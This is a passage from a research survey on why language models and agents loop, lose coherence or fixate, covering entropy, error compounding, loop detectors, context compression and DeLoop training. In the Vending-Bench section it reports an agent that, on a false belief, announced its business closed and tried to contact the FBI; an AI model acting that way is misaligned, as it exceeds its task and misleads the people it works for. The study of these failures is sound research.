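In the ordinary version of the hard task, the model's probability of going back stayed roughly constant no matter how often it had already gone back. Pipis and colleagues then made 0.1% of the training examples pure loops between the start and the junction. The probability of going back then rose towards 1 as a loop continued, much like the self-reinforcement seen in language models. In one version of the task at temperature 0.2, the average number of returns from the junction rose from 6 to 34.

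So few looping examples are enough probably because ordinary training walks rarely repeat the same trip many times. In an ordinary walk, the chance of going to the junction and straight back is 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.21, so the chance of six such trips in a row is about 0.00009. The looping examples, which make up one in 1,000 training examples, always make these six trips. After six trips, the text is about 12 times as likely to come from a looping example as from an ordinary one, so a good predictor should give a seventh trip a high probability.

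Xu and colleagues doubted that self-reinforcement comes from imitating repeated sentences, because such sentences are so rare in training text. The graph experiment shows that rarity alone doesn't rule out imitation, though web text is far more varied than these walks. The effect also depends on the task. When the errors were small and correlated, looping examples had to make up 1% of the data to produce a similar rise.

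### Why temperature is a stopgap

Raising the temperature lets a model escape a loop by sometimes picking something other than its top choice, but it does not teach the model which step is right. In a version of the hard graph task whose training walks sometimes explored wrong branches, the model rarely looped at temperature 1. Its walks still averaged 67.4 steps, compared with 24.6 for a perfect learner. It reached the goal within the length limit in 72% of tests, while a perfect learner would almost always reach it.

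Temperature is enough when the errors are small. In the task with correlated errors, walks at temperature 1 took an average of 29.6 steps, compared with 29.9 for a perfect learner, and about 99% reached the goal.

Real reasoning models look more like the hard case. The OpenThinker3 models wrote longer responses than their teacher even at temperatures where they seldom looped. Length alone is weak evidence because a less capable model might need more steps anyway, so Pipis and colleagues also examined two loops directly. They cut one of OpenThinker3-1.5B's solutions just before its final loop and had both it and its teacher continue from there 50 times. GPT-5 judged whether each continuation contained a useful insight into the problem. At temperature 0.7, 1 of the student's continuations did, compared with 34 of the teacher's. Raising the temperature to 1 increased the student's count to 8,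 still far below the teacher's 32.

In the other solution, the student had already repeated a mistake several times before entering its final loop. When the teacher continued from inside that loop with greedy decoding, it also got stuck in all five attempts, although it had recovered easily from an earlier point in the same solution. A model can evidently get stuck when continuing confused text that it would not have written itself.

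Temperature has a similarly limited effect outside mathematics. *When Reasoning Supervision Hurts* (2026) trained models to reason about short stories before reviewing them. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 cut Qwen3-8B's loop rate on 200 stories from 14.5% to 4.5%. Most of the loops repeated a qualification, a quotation or a piece of evidence. When Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B both looped on a story, they failed at the same reviewing criterion 97% of the time, compared with the 77% expected by chance. This suggests that particular parts of a task cause loops, as the learning account predicts.

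Training that rewards progress may reduce looping more than adjusting the temperature does. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) scored the individual steps of a solution during reinforcement learning. Qwen3-8B's loop rate on AIME 2025 was 26.5% after this training, compared with 48.1% after training with ordinary rubric rewards. But the paper's broad definition of a loop included any response with more than 20 self-correction phrases. After step-wise training, 42.5% of the looping responses were still correct, so some probably contained useful checking.

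### Problems designed to cause loops

*Circular Reasoning* introduces LoopBench, a set of 700 problems that tend to make models loop. Three of its seven tasks require long calculations, such as finding a square root to hundreds of decimal places. The other four are logic and planning tasks, such as the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. The instructions forbid skipping steps.

The paper distinguishes *numerical loops*, in which digits repeat for more than 500 tokens, from *statement loops*, in which sentences repeat. The table shows the percentage of problems on which each kind occurred. The open models ran at temperature 0.6 with a mild repetition penalty, and the closed models ran at their default settings.

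| Model | Numerical loops | Statement loops |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 17.1 | 44.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 19.1 | 37.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 14.0 | 36.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 18.9 | 10.4 |
| Qwen3-14B | 22.0 | 5.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 26.4 | 4.3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 24.8 | 0.6 |
| MiMo-V2-Flash, thinking (closed) | 18.6 | 4.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, thinking (closed) | 5.0 | 0.3 |
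| Claude Opus 4.1, thinking (closed) | 4.4 | 0.3 |

Numerical loops occurred in every type of model, including base models, and persisted at temperature 1. Statement loops were mostly confined to reasoning models. Loops were far more common in these tests than in normal use. On AIME 2025, nearly all the closed models produced none.

*Circular Reasoning* finds no significant link between looping and either model size or distillation, which seems to contradict Pipis and colleagues. Separating the types of loop in the table may partly reconcile the findings. In both the distilled Qwen models and Qwen3, larger models produced fewer statement loops, which are closer to the loops in AIME solutions. Larger Qwen3 models produced more numerical loops, which hides this trend in the total. The evidence on distillation is more mixed, and distilled models don't always loop heavily. A newer 8-billion-parameter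 model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 looped on only 15% of the problems, about half as often as Qwen3-8B.

The two kinds of loop also start differently. In a numerical loop, a long run of similar digits, such as the zeros in 0.0000, fills the recent context and the model continues it. A statement loop usually begins when the model can't solve the problem but doesn't stop, and words such as "But" and "Wait" become unusually frequent. Lazaridis and colleagues saw similar endless self-corrections in Gemma 4, with lines such as "I must be hallucinating" and "Let me start over".

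### Detecting loops from internal states

*Word Salad Chopper* (Xie, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) uses the network's internal states, rather than a search for repeated strings, to detect loops whose wording changes. It divides a chain of thought into paragraphs and labels a paragraph "word salad" if its embedding is almost identical to that of an earlier one. On GPQA science questions, such paragraphs contained more than 55% of the tokens from three distilled DeepSeek-R1 models at temperature 0.

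Comparing every paragraph with all the earlier ones is too slow during generation, so Xie and colleagues trained a *linear classifier*, which computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the network's last layer at the end of each paragraph. For the 7-billion-parameter model, it identified word salad with 78% to 94% accuracy, depending on the test and temperature. After two flagged paragraphs in a row, the software deletes the text from that point, adds a prompt to continue, and lets the model generate a fixed number of further tokens. The table shows the results on GPQA.

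| Model and temperature | Tokens before | Tokens after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5B, 0 | 23,449 | 10,004 | 32.8% | 31.8% |
| Qwen-7B, 0 | 12,974 | 6,027 | 45.0% | 42.4% |
| Qwen-1.5B, 0.6 | 7,790 | 5,708 | 35.9% | 35.4% |
| Qwen-7B, 0.6 | 6,201 | 5,345 | 43.4% | 43.4% |
| Llama-8B, 0.6 | 7,061 | 6,604 | 44.4% | 44.4% |

The savings are large under greedy decoding but modest at a temperature of 0.6, which DeepSeek recommends for these models. At temperature 0, most paragraphs after word salad began were also word salad, which fits Xie and colleagues' argument that a model rarely escapes it. At 0.6, only 22% of the 7B model's later paragraphs on MATH-500 were word salad, so the model often went on to write something new. Some outputs also fell back into a loop after the deletion.

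Xie and colleagues describe looping models as "self-aware", but the classifier shows only that the internal state contains information about repetition. That information doesn't necessarily affect what the model writes next.

*Circular Reasoning* tries to predict a statement loop before the words start repeating. It applies a linear classifier to each sentence and keeps a running total of the scores:

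$$S_i = \max(0,\ S_{i-1} + x_i - r)$$

Here x is the score of the latest sentence and r is the average score in normal text. The effect of a brief spike fades, but sustained high scores raise the total until it triggers an alarm. Across eight models, this method predicted 64% to 76% of loops, typically more than 1,300 tokens in advance, and raised false alarms on 24% to 34% of normal outputs.

That false-alarm rate is too high for most uses. Suppose 5% of outputs loop, and the detector catches 74% of those and wrongly flags 24% of the rest. Out of 1,000 outputs, it would correctly flag 37 and wrongly flag 228. Stopping at every alarm would interrupt far more normal outputs than looping ones, so a milder response, such as checking more closely for repetition, would make more sense.

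### Settings and reports from current products

Loops remain a practical concern for model developers. DeepSeek recommends a temperature between 0.5 and 0.7 for DeepSeek-R1 "to prevent endless repetitions or incoherent outputs", and *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* notes that the Qwen team recommends 0.6 for Qwen3's reasoning mode.

Recommended temperatures are higher for newer models. Qwen suggests a temperature of 1 and a presence penalty of 1.5 for general reasoning with Qwen3.5-9B. According to *prompting deepseek r1*, a guide from the hosting company Together AI, DeepSeek recommends 1 for V4 Pro, and lower values can make the chain of thought collapse. Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* strongly recommends leaving the temperature at 1 because lower values may cause looping, particularly in complex mathematics and reasoning.

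Gemini 3.6 Flash, released in July 2026, ignores any temperature the user sets, and Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* says that requests with a custom frequency or presence penalty return an error. Users therefore can't cause loops by lowering the temperature or use those penalties to stop them. Google also lists less "execution loop spiraling" among the model's improvements over Gemini 3.5.

Users have reported similar failures. In a post titled *Gemini 3 Flash Preview* on Google's developer forum, a user reported endless reasoning in 3% to 5% of requests. On a programming problem about toggling bits, the model kept testing its solution on one large number after another until it reached the token limit. The user had set the temperature to 0, against Google's advice, and a Google employee couldn't reproduce the loop at first.

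The recommended settings don't always help. In the Nvidia forum thread *Qwen/Qwen3.6-35B-A3B (and FP8) has landed*, a user reported trying many settings, starting with the recommended ones, and said that even the most stable combination led to repetition at around 30,000 tokens of context.

*Building Multilingual Bridges* (2026) measured repetition more systematically and found that models with longer chains of thought also repeated more four-token phrases. Length alone explains some of that increase. But Qwen3.5-4B repeated itself most on the tasks where it performed worst, and the researchers read its chains of thought and confirmed that many were loops.

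## Loss of coherence and drift of topic in long output

A long output can also go wrong without repeating anything. In *coherence decay*, the text loses consistency and sense as it grows. In *topic drift*, each sentence still makes sense, but the text moves away from its subject. *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (Braverman, Chen and colleagues, 2019) includes a sample with some of both. A transformer began by plausibly describing Bluepoint Games, a publisher of virtual worlds. More than a hundred tokens later, it introduced the CEO of "MyNet-SheltetWeb and the three previous Developers of MySQL", and the company had become Blue-Mountain.

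The entropy of the model's next-token distribution helps distinguish loops from decay, because it falls during a loop and usually rises during decay. Topic drift may not affect entropy, because a fluent paragraph on the wrong subject can be as predictable as one on the right subject.

### Entropy that rises with length

Braverman and colleagues compared each model's perplexity on real text with its perplexity on its own long output. If a model matched human language exactly, the two would be equal.

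| Model | Real text | The model's own output |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network, Penn Treebank | 58.3 | 93.1 |
| Recurrent network, Billion Word corpus | 29.8 | 49.4 |
| Transformer, Billion Word corpus | 28.1 | 34.7 |
| GPT-2, web pages | 23.7 | 61.2 |

They also prove that a low training loss can't rule this out. Their worst case is a model that writes perfectly but has a small chance, at each word, of switching permanently to random words. If that chance is 1 in 1,000, the flaw raises perplexity on real text by at most about 0.1%. But the model would switch at some point in 63% of 1,000-word texts, and on average 37% of the words across all the texts would be random.

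As a remedy, Braverman and colleagues lowered the probability of words that would make the model less certain about the following word. This cut the perplexity of a recurrent network's long output by almost 20 points. With the same correction, a transformer wrote a shorter text about Bluepoint Games that stayed on topic, although it invented a "BRAVIA family" of PlayStation machines.

### Whether larger models drift less

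Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, tested whether scale solves the problem. They used four families of base models, with up to 72 billion parameters, to continue Wikipedia articles, stories and computer programs for up to 1,024 tokens. The models' average loss on human text stayed level or fell slightly as the text went on, but their entropy rose over the course of their own output.

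The gap between the two shrank with model size, but very slowly for prose. It was roughly proportional to the number of parameters raised to the power −0.05 for prose and −0.3 for code, so a model ten times as large would have a gap about 11% smaller for prose and 50% smaller for code. The prose gap shrank faster in the newer families, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, with an exponent of about −0.13, or a 26% reduction for the same increase in size.

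Cao and colleagues suggest that rare words are responsible. In their simplified model, the text goes off course whenever it includes a word that appeared only once in training. If s is the Zipf coefficient and m is the number of training tokens, the chance of writing such a word is proportional to

$$m^{1/s - 1}$$

For prose, s is about 1, so more data hardly helps because it keeps introducing new rare words. For code, s is about 1.5, which gives an exponent of −0.33, close to the measured value. This match is encouraging but is based on only three datasets.

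Deployed models can still write long, coherent texts because a lower temperature and instruction tuning both reduce entropy. Cao and colleagues found that both methods also made human text less probable under the model, which they treat as a loss of diversity. The largest instruction-tuned models ended up with too little entropy. The researchers prove that entropy can in principle be corrected without this loss of diversity, but their method would need a separate predictor for every candidate token at every step.

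### The argument that errors must compound

Yann LeCun, a deep learning pioneer and former chief AI scientist at Meta, has argued that writing one token at a time makes long outputs fail. If each step has a probability e of taking the text outside the set of acceptable answers, the chance that n steps all succeed is

$$(1-e)^n$$

If each step has a 1% chance of error and errors are independent, 100 steps all succeed 37% of the time. Yann LeCun, who argues that errors compound this way, calls independence "a very strong assumption" in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*.

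Miranda (2026) identifies two further assumptions in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*: that the error rate is constant and that the model never repairs an error. The table uses invented numbers to show how much these assumptions matter.

| Assumption | Success after 10 steps | After 100 | After 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% error rate, independent errors, no repair | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
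| Same average rate, but a tenth of texts have all the errors | 93% | 90% | 90% |
| Only 9% of steps can fail, each at a 1% rate | 99% | 91% | 40% |
| 1% error rate, with a 20% chance of repair at each later step | 96% | 95% | 95% |

The last row gives the probability that the text is on course at the end, even if it contained errors earlier. This measure suits a chain of thought, where only the final answer matters, but not a published article, where early errors remain in the text.

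In *contra lecun on autoregressive llms are doomed*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one commenter points out that a model reasoning step by step can write a wrong answer and then correct it, so the chance of error can fall as the text gets longer. Another replies that long outputs still take the model further from anything in its training data. The entropy measurements support this reply for base models, but they don't show that these models can't recover. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) derives a decline in reliability with length, but only by assuming that later tokens never undo an earlier error.

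Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Exponential Decay* that only about 5% to 10% of tokens depend on distant context and that the rest become easier to predict as the text grows. If the share of these critical tokens stayed at 9%, the chance of a correct output would still fall exponentially with length, though about 11 times more slowly. To avoid exponential decline, the number of critical tokens would have to grow more slowly than the text. Arbuzov and colleagues think it does, but they have not measured it.

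The formula can also support optimism, because a small gain in accuracy per step greatly increases the number of steps a model can complete. Sinha and colleagues use it to calculate that a model has a 50% chance of completing 69 steps at 99% accuracy per step, and 693 steps at 99.9%. In their 2025 tests, GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If the error rate was constant, GPT-5 made an uncorrected error about once in 10,000 steps.

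### How success falls with task length

The formula can be tested against results from agents, which carry out tasks over many steps. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Toby Ord proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute a person would need to do the task. If so, the tasks an agent completes 80% of the time should be about a third as long as those it completes half the time. But in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the evaluation group METR found that they were only a quarter to a sixth as long.

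In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord has since abandoned the constant failure rate and concluded that agents become less likely to fail as a task continues. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) objects that the data can't establish this. An agent's failure rate could be constant within each task but differ between tasks. The combined rate would still seem to fall, because the tasks with high failure rates would mostly end early.

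*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) analysed 10,664 runs and found that an exponential decline in success with length fitted best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. In the other eight, success stayed nearly perfect up to a critical length and then dropped. The paper compared exponential decline only with a straight line and a threshold, so the result doesn't rule out that models repair some of their errors. The rate of decline depended almost as much on the task as on the model, so no single error rate describes a model.

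### When past errors cause new ones

Self-conditioning, in which a model's past errors make later ones more likely, has no effect in LeCun's formula because a single error already counts as failure. But it weakens the argument from repair. In the last row of the table of assumptions, reducing the chance of repair from 20% to 1% would cut long-run success from 95% to 50%.

In Sinha and colleagues' running-total task, Qwen3-32B nearly always got the first step right when it answered without reasoning. By turn 15, fewer than half of its runs were still free of errors. The longer context and the model's own mistakes both contributed to the decline, but only the effect of the context shrank in larger models.

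Sinha and colleagues suggest that self-conditioning comes from the same ability that lets models learn from examples in a prompt. A model trained to predict likely continuations may predict more wrong answers after a record full of them. Asking models to check their work did not fully solve the problem, but removing earlier turns from the context reduced it.

Qwen3's reasoning models were unaffected, and their chains of thought did not refer to their earlier answers. Reinforcement learning may have made them less likely to continue a pattern, or the software may have helped by removing earlier chains of thought from the context. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

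### Getting lost in a conversation

Reasoning helped less when users revealed a task bit by bit. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split 600 instructions into pieces. For example, one simulated user first asked how long it would take until Jay was ready for a snowball fight, and later mentioned how many snowballs he could make per hour and how many melted. The researchers ran more than 200,000 conversations with 15 models on six kinds of task, including programming, arithmetic and summarizing.

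Models performed 39% worse on average when they received an instruction in pieces over several messages than when they received the full instruction at once. They did 95% as well as with the full instruction when all the pieces came in one message, so the wording of the pieces wasn't the main problem. Scores from each model's best runs fell by only 16%, while the gap between its best and worst runs more than doubled, which suggests that the models could often still do the task, but much less reliably.

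Laban and colleagues found that when an instruction was split into pieces, models tended to answer too early, fill the gaps with assumptions, and then rely on their own earlier attempts. The problem doesn't seem to come from errors compounding with length, because in a smaller test with GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, splitting an instruction into two pieces caused about as much trouble as splitting it into eight. The reasoning models o3 and DeepSeek-R1 did no better than the others, and their longer replies left room for more assumptions.

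Another comparison suggests that the earlier attempts lower the score. When the user restated everything in a final message, GPT-4o's score on four tasks rose from 59% to 77%. With the same pieces in a single opening message, it scored 91%. The model had all the information in both cases, so the earlier conversation probably caused the remaining gap. The models date from 2025 or earlier and the users were simulated, so the size of the effect may differ in current products.

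A conversation can also change a model's character while its answers remain fluent. This is called *persona drift*. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) reviews several studies of it. In one, Llama-2-70B drifted significantly within eight rounds of talking to itself. In another, Lu and co-authors (2026) identified an *Assistant Axis*, a direction in a model's internal activations linked to its usual assistant persona.

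Models drifted along this axis in long conversations, particularly when they discussed their own nature or talked to emotionally vulnerable users. Ko and Geiping also discuss the possible explanation that training never fully defines the assistant's character, so the model fills the gaps with patterns from its training data.

### Nonsense caused by a software fault

Incoherence can also come from the software that runs a model rather than from the probabilities the model learned. On 20 February 2024, ChatGPT began giving some users rambling nonsense, including answers that switched between languages. OpenAI traced the failure to a bug in this software. On certain configurations of graphics chips, the low-level programs that do the network's arithmetic gave incorrect results, which led the system to choose the wrong tokens. Loose sampling can produce similar text.

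OpenAI fixed the problem by the next day. Its short public explanation didn't say how far the probabilities had shifted or how many answers were affected. When a deployed model suddenly becomes incoherent, a sensible first check is to run the same model with the same settings on different hardware. If the nonsense disappears, training is probably not the cause.

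## Repeated actions and fixation in long agent runs

An agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools, such as a web search or a command that runs code. The software around the model, called the *harness*, runs each call, adds the result to the context and prompts the model for its next step. An agent can get stuck without writing repetitive text. It may write new reasoning each time but still make the same call, or make different calls based on the same mistaken plan.

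### When a repeated call is a loop

*DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) counts an action as looping if the agent repeats an earlier call with the same arguments and gets exactly the same result, even if other calls come in between. In one run, an agent counting clusters of online servers on a grid searched three times for an unvisited server and got the same coordinates each time, because it had not marked that server as visited.

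The rule treats a repeated call as a justified retry if it returns something new, as when an agent reruns a test after changing the code. Because the rule depends only on the result, it also flags some sensible checks, such as looking twice for an email that hasn't arrived. A run counts as looping if it contains even one looping action, a much looser standard than text-loop detectors use.

An agent may also keep running because its program has no stopping rule. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, searched the source code of 6,549 agent projects for this fault and confirmed 68 cases in 47 projects. In one, the program kept calling the model for as long as the model requested web searches, without limiting the number of searches. This fault is distinct from repetition, because such an agent could make a new and useful search every time, while an agent with a strict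 step limit can still loop until it reaches the limit.

Fixation, or persistence in a mistaken idea, can occur even when every call is different and returns something new.

### How compressing the history adds loops

Long runs can produce more text than fits in the context, so many harnesses compress the history. In the main set-up that Chen and colleagues tested, the harness did this whenever the history passed 4,096 tokens. It kept the instructions, the task and the six most recent messages, and replaced everything in between with a summary that the model wrote.

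On CodeGym, which turns programming problems into tasks that an agent solves with tools, compression raised the share of Qwen3-8B's runs that contained a loop from 29.0% to 57.3%. Compressing at 2,048 tokens raised it to 64.7%.

The extra loops came from repeating calls that the harness had summarized. With compression, 25.2% of runs repeated a call whose full text was still in the context, close to the 29.0% that looped without compression. Another 32.1% repeated only calls that the summary had replaced. Even with summaries designed to record past actions, 52.0% to 62.7% of runs still looped.

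The effect of compression varied between models. On the tasks long enough to trigger compression, Gemini 3.1 Pro looped in 33.1% of runs with the full history and 61.9% with compression. Llama-3.1-8B looped in about 44% of runs either way. The token limits in these tests were very low for current models, so the figures are weak evidence of how often commercial agents loop.

Runs with loops failed more often. With compression, Gemini 3.1 Pro failed 48% of its looping runs and 12% of the others, while Qwen3-8B failed 85% and 68%. This doesn't show that loops caused the failures, because a hard task gives an agent more chances both to loop and to fail.

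### Training on the agent's own recoveries

A better test is to remove the loops and see whether agents succeed more often. Chen and colleagues did this with DPO, the preference training that other teams have used against text loops. For each looping action, they looked for the first later action in the same run that was different and did not loop, then trained the model to prefer that action at the point where it had looped. In the server example, they trained the model to prefer marking the server as visited over repeating the search.

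The method, also called DeLoop, needs no correct answers, so it can use failed runs, which supplied 83% of the 8,000 training pairs for Qwen3-8B. The table shows the results with compression.

| Model | Runs with a loop, before | After | Tasks solved, before | After | Steps per task, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 57.3% | 6.1% | 25.1% | 25.9% | 15.0 | 4.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 42.9% | 12.3% | 45.1% | 52.3% | 15.3 | 8.2 |
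| Qwen3-32B | 38.5% | 12.9% | 37.7% | 44.8% | 13.5 | 8.8 |

The larger models solved about seven percentage points more tasks, so loops probably caused some of their failures. Qwen3-8B barely improved, which suggests that it looped mostly because it couldn't do the tasks.

Shorter runs account for part of the fall in looping. At points where the untrained Qwen3-8B had looped, the trained model ended the task 24.0% of the time, compared with 3.6% before training. It took the recorded recovery roughly 20% of the time, about as often as before. But the trained model also looped less at the same stage of a run. Between the sixth and tenth steps, the share of looping actions fell from 22.3% to 4.1%.

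The choice of recovery action also mattered, since 41.9% of runs still looped when the researchers replaced each preferred action with a random one from the same history.

Chen and colleagues tested a harness that refused to run any call the agent had already made and instead returned the earlier result with a warning. Only 5.7% of runs then executed a looping call, but the agent still tried to repeat a call in 71.3% of tasks, compared with 69.8% without the blocker and 13.6% with DeLoop. With the blocker, the agent took almost as many steps as before and solved no more tasks. A blocker that refuses every repeat also prevents justified retries, and the earlier result it returns may be out of date.

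Remedies for text loops did not help either. Raising the temperature from 0 to 0.7 increased the share of looping runs from 57.3% to 63.3%, and a repetition penalty of 1.2 increased it to 65.7%. Both settings change the wording, but differently worded reasoning can still lead to the same call.

### Does a record of a call prevent repetition?

The compression results suggest that agents repeat calls partly because they lose the record of having made them. To test this, Chen and colleagues took 300 points from Qwen3-8B's runs and sampled the next action with and without the record of the latest completed call. The agent repeated that call in 3.3% of samples with the record and 48.8% without it.

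By contrast, Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, found that seeing a faulty call fail made six smaller models more likely, on average, to repeat it. Each test paired a task with a call containing a deliberate mistake, such as a missing argument. Gumaan measured the call's probability relative to three alternatives, first with no attempt in the context and then after a record of the call and its error message. The average rose from 0.06 to 0.54.

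| Model | Before the attempt | After the recorded failure |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | 0.14 | 0.88 |
| SmolLM2-360M | 0.12 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.01 | 0.60 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.01 | 0.30 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 0.05 | 0.48 |

In two of these models, recording the same failure a second time made the call about 28 times as probable as it was after the first. This looks like the self-reinforcement of repeated sentences, and induction heads may contribute to it.

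Model size may explain part of the conflict. The effect was smaller in larger SmolLM2 models, and none of Gumaan's models had more than 1.7 billion parameters, whereas Qwen3-8B has about 8 billion. A line fitted to the six models reaches zero effect at about 38 billion parameters. But that estimate ranges from 20 to 79 billion when one model at a time is left out, and Gumaan advises against using it as a forecast. On that line, an 8-billion-parameter model would still be more likely to repeat a recorded failure.

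Tests of larger models show that stronger agents recover from errors more often, though these tests don't isolate the effect of the record. *SciAgentGym* (Shen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents science problems and a large set of tools. Qwen3-VL-8B averaged 16.55 calls per task and solved 23.4% of them, while GPT-5 averaged 3.41 calls and solved 41.3%. The weaker models often kept making similar calls after an error. But across all the models, the number of calls was only weakly related to success.

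Another possible explanation is that agents repeat failed calls because the job is still undone, and have no reason to repeat completed ones. Gumaan's results count against this for small models. Replacing the error message with a neutral acknowledgement preserved 83% of the effect, and a message reporting success made little difference. The effect came mainly from having the text of the call in the context.

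Qwen3-8B seems to use the result of a call. Chen and colleagues compared points where the model had looped with points where a retry was reasonable because the same call had earlier returned something different. The table shows how often the model made the call in each case.

| What the context contained | At looping points | At reasonable retries |
|---|---|---|
| History before the call first ran | 73.7% | 68.4% |
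| The same history, with a note that the agent had proposed the call but not run it | 73.9% | 66.7% |
| Full history, including the earlier call and result | 16.5% | 51.7% |
| Full history without that record | 53.3% | 64.8% |

The record of a call reduced pointless repeats much more than reasonable retries. Mentioning the call as a proposal had almost no effect, so the text alone did not make Qwen3-8B more likely to produce the call. But Chen and colleagues did not separate successful calls from failed ones, so we can't tell from the comparison whether failure itself matters.

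The call's probability before the first attempt probably explains more of the conflict than size or outcome. Gumaan inserted mistakes that the models were unlikely to make, so their probability could rise a lot but fall only a little. Chen and colleagues studied calls that the agent had chosen itself and would often choose again if nothing in the context discouraged it.

A second experiment by Gumaan supports this explanation. Qwen2.5-0.5B worked freely on 24 tasks, so the failed calls were its own. When its failures stayed in the context, 31% of its failed actions exactly repeated an earlier failed one. Deleting the failures raised this to 80%, so removing the record can increase repetition even in a very small model. Greedy decoding made the effect stronger, because deleting a failure restores the context that produced it. To settle the question, researchers would need to test successful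 and failed calls with equal starting probabilities on both small and large models.

Gumaan concludes that the context should change after a failed call and should not include the call itself. Replacing the call with a short description of the error lowered the share of exact repeats from 31% to 16%, although the difference was not statistically significant. Preventing the model from writing the same call again lowered it to 8%. Neither change helped the agent solve more tasks.

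Even false information can interrupt a loop. Zenkri and Brock (2026), in *Probing an Embodied LLM*, gave GPT-4o simulated mechanical puzzles in which the position of each part determines which others can move. The model solved 23.3% of the puzzles when it received accurate reports of its actions' results. When the software randomly reversed 40% of the reports, the model solved about 2.85 times as many and repeated fewer sequences of actions. The experiment had only 30 trials at each reversal rate, and it showed only a correlation between fewer repeats and greater success.

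### Fixation on a false belief

Backlund and Petersson (2025) describe a clear case of fixation in *Vending-Bench*. Their agents ran a simulated vending machine, ordering stock by email, setting prices and paying a $2 daily fee. Each agent started with $500 and could see the last 30,000 tokens of its history and any notes it looked up. Each model had five runs of up to 2,000 messages.

In its shortest run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet acted as if its orders had arrived when they had not, so its attempts to stock the machine failed. It misread the rules, treating ten days without sales as the end of the business. It looked for a support team that did not exist, sent emails about a "critical system failure" and announced that the business had closed. When the daily fee continued, it tried to contact the FBI. A detector that looks for identical calls could miss most of this, because the agent kept taking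 new steps based on the same false belief.

The same model also had the best average result, a final net worth of $2,218, compared with $844 for the one person who tried the task, but its worst run ended with $476. Every model had runs that went badly wrong. Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between these breakdowns and the point at which the context filled up, so forgetting doesn't seem to be the main cause. Errors that stay in the context may matter more. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, failed attempts led to new attempts with similar errors.

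Long runs don't always end this way. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's technical report on the model family, describes a Gemini 2.5 Pro agent that played a Pokémon game to the end. It pursued its goals through what the report calls "real and hallucinated setbacks", so at least some of its false beliefs did not stop it. The agent had help from two specially prompted copies of the model, one for finding routes and one for solving boulder puzzles, so its success reflects the whole system and not only the model.

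An agent can also fixate on ideas that are reasonable in themselves. In 2026, one developer described running a single agent continuously on a hard mathematics problem. It worked productively for nearly an hour, but its compressed memory gradually filled with failed approaches. It then sometimes fell into what the developer called a "content rut", returning to the same genuine ideas without making progress.

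Telling the agent to stop or giving it a new subject was not enough to end at least one of its other repetitive states. Deleting the most recent part of its reasoning worked more reliably, but other kinds of repetition then appeared. This is an informal account of one person's system, but it resembles the LoopGuard experiments, in which deleting repeated text ended one loop but the model often entered another.

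### Newer models

Newer, more capable models still loop on CodeGym. With a compressed history, Qwen3.5-9B looped in 54.7% of runs, almost as often as Qwen3-8B, although it solved about twice as many tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro looped in 21.3% of runs even with the full history.

The evidence on fixation is less direct, because researchers have moved to harder tests. Vending-Bench 2 lasts a simulated year, and several agents compete in a related test. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) go further in *AutoVend*, giving one agent 20 machines, a shared warehouse and 1,372 products to choose from. They tested Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3-Flash for 180 simulated days.

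Four of the five earned less than a simple program that managed stock by fixed rules. Shi and colleagues found that the agents had trouble turning feedback into better policies. That trouble could include fixation, but an agent can also keep changing its policy without improving it. The task is also much harder than running one machine, so the results don't show whether these models would still break down as Claude 3.5 Sonnet did in 2025.

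## Mechanical loops and recurring themes as kinds of attractor

Researchers use the word *attractor* both when a model gets stuck repeating one sentence and when conversations between two chatbots keep ending in talk of cosmic unity. The term comes from the mathematics of *dynamical systems*, which studies processes that repeatedly apply the same rule to their own output.

An attractor is a state, or set of states, that such a process reaches from many starting points and returns to after small disturbances. The starting points that lead to it form its *basin*. A *fixed point* is a state that the rule leaves unchanged, and a *cycle* is a series of states that the process repeats forever.

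For example, the rule "halve the number and add 1" turns 10 into 6, then 4, 3, 2.5 and so on towards the fixed point 2. Every starting number leads towards 2, so 2 is an attractor and all numbers are in its basin. The rule "subtract the number from 10" turns 3 into 7 and 7 back into 3. This cycle is not an attractor, because if the 3 is changed to a 4, the process alternates between 4 and 6 and never returns to 3 and 7.

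### Why greedy decoding must end in a cycle

Suppose the software keeps only the latest K tokens as context. With a vocabulary of V tokens, there are V^K possible full contexts. Under greedy decoding, each context always leads to the same next one, so unless the model ends the text first, generation must return to an earlier context within V^K steps. It then repeats the same sequence of tokens forever.

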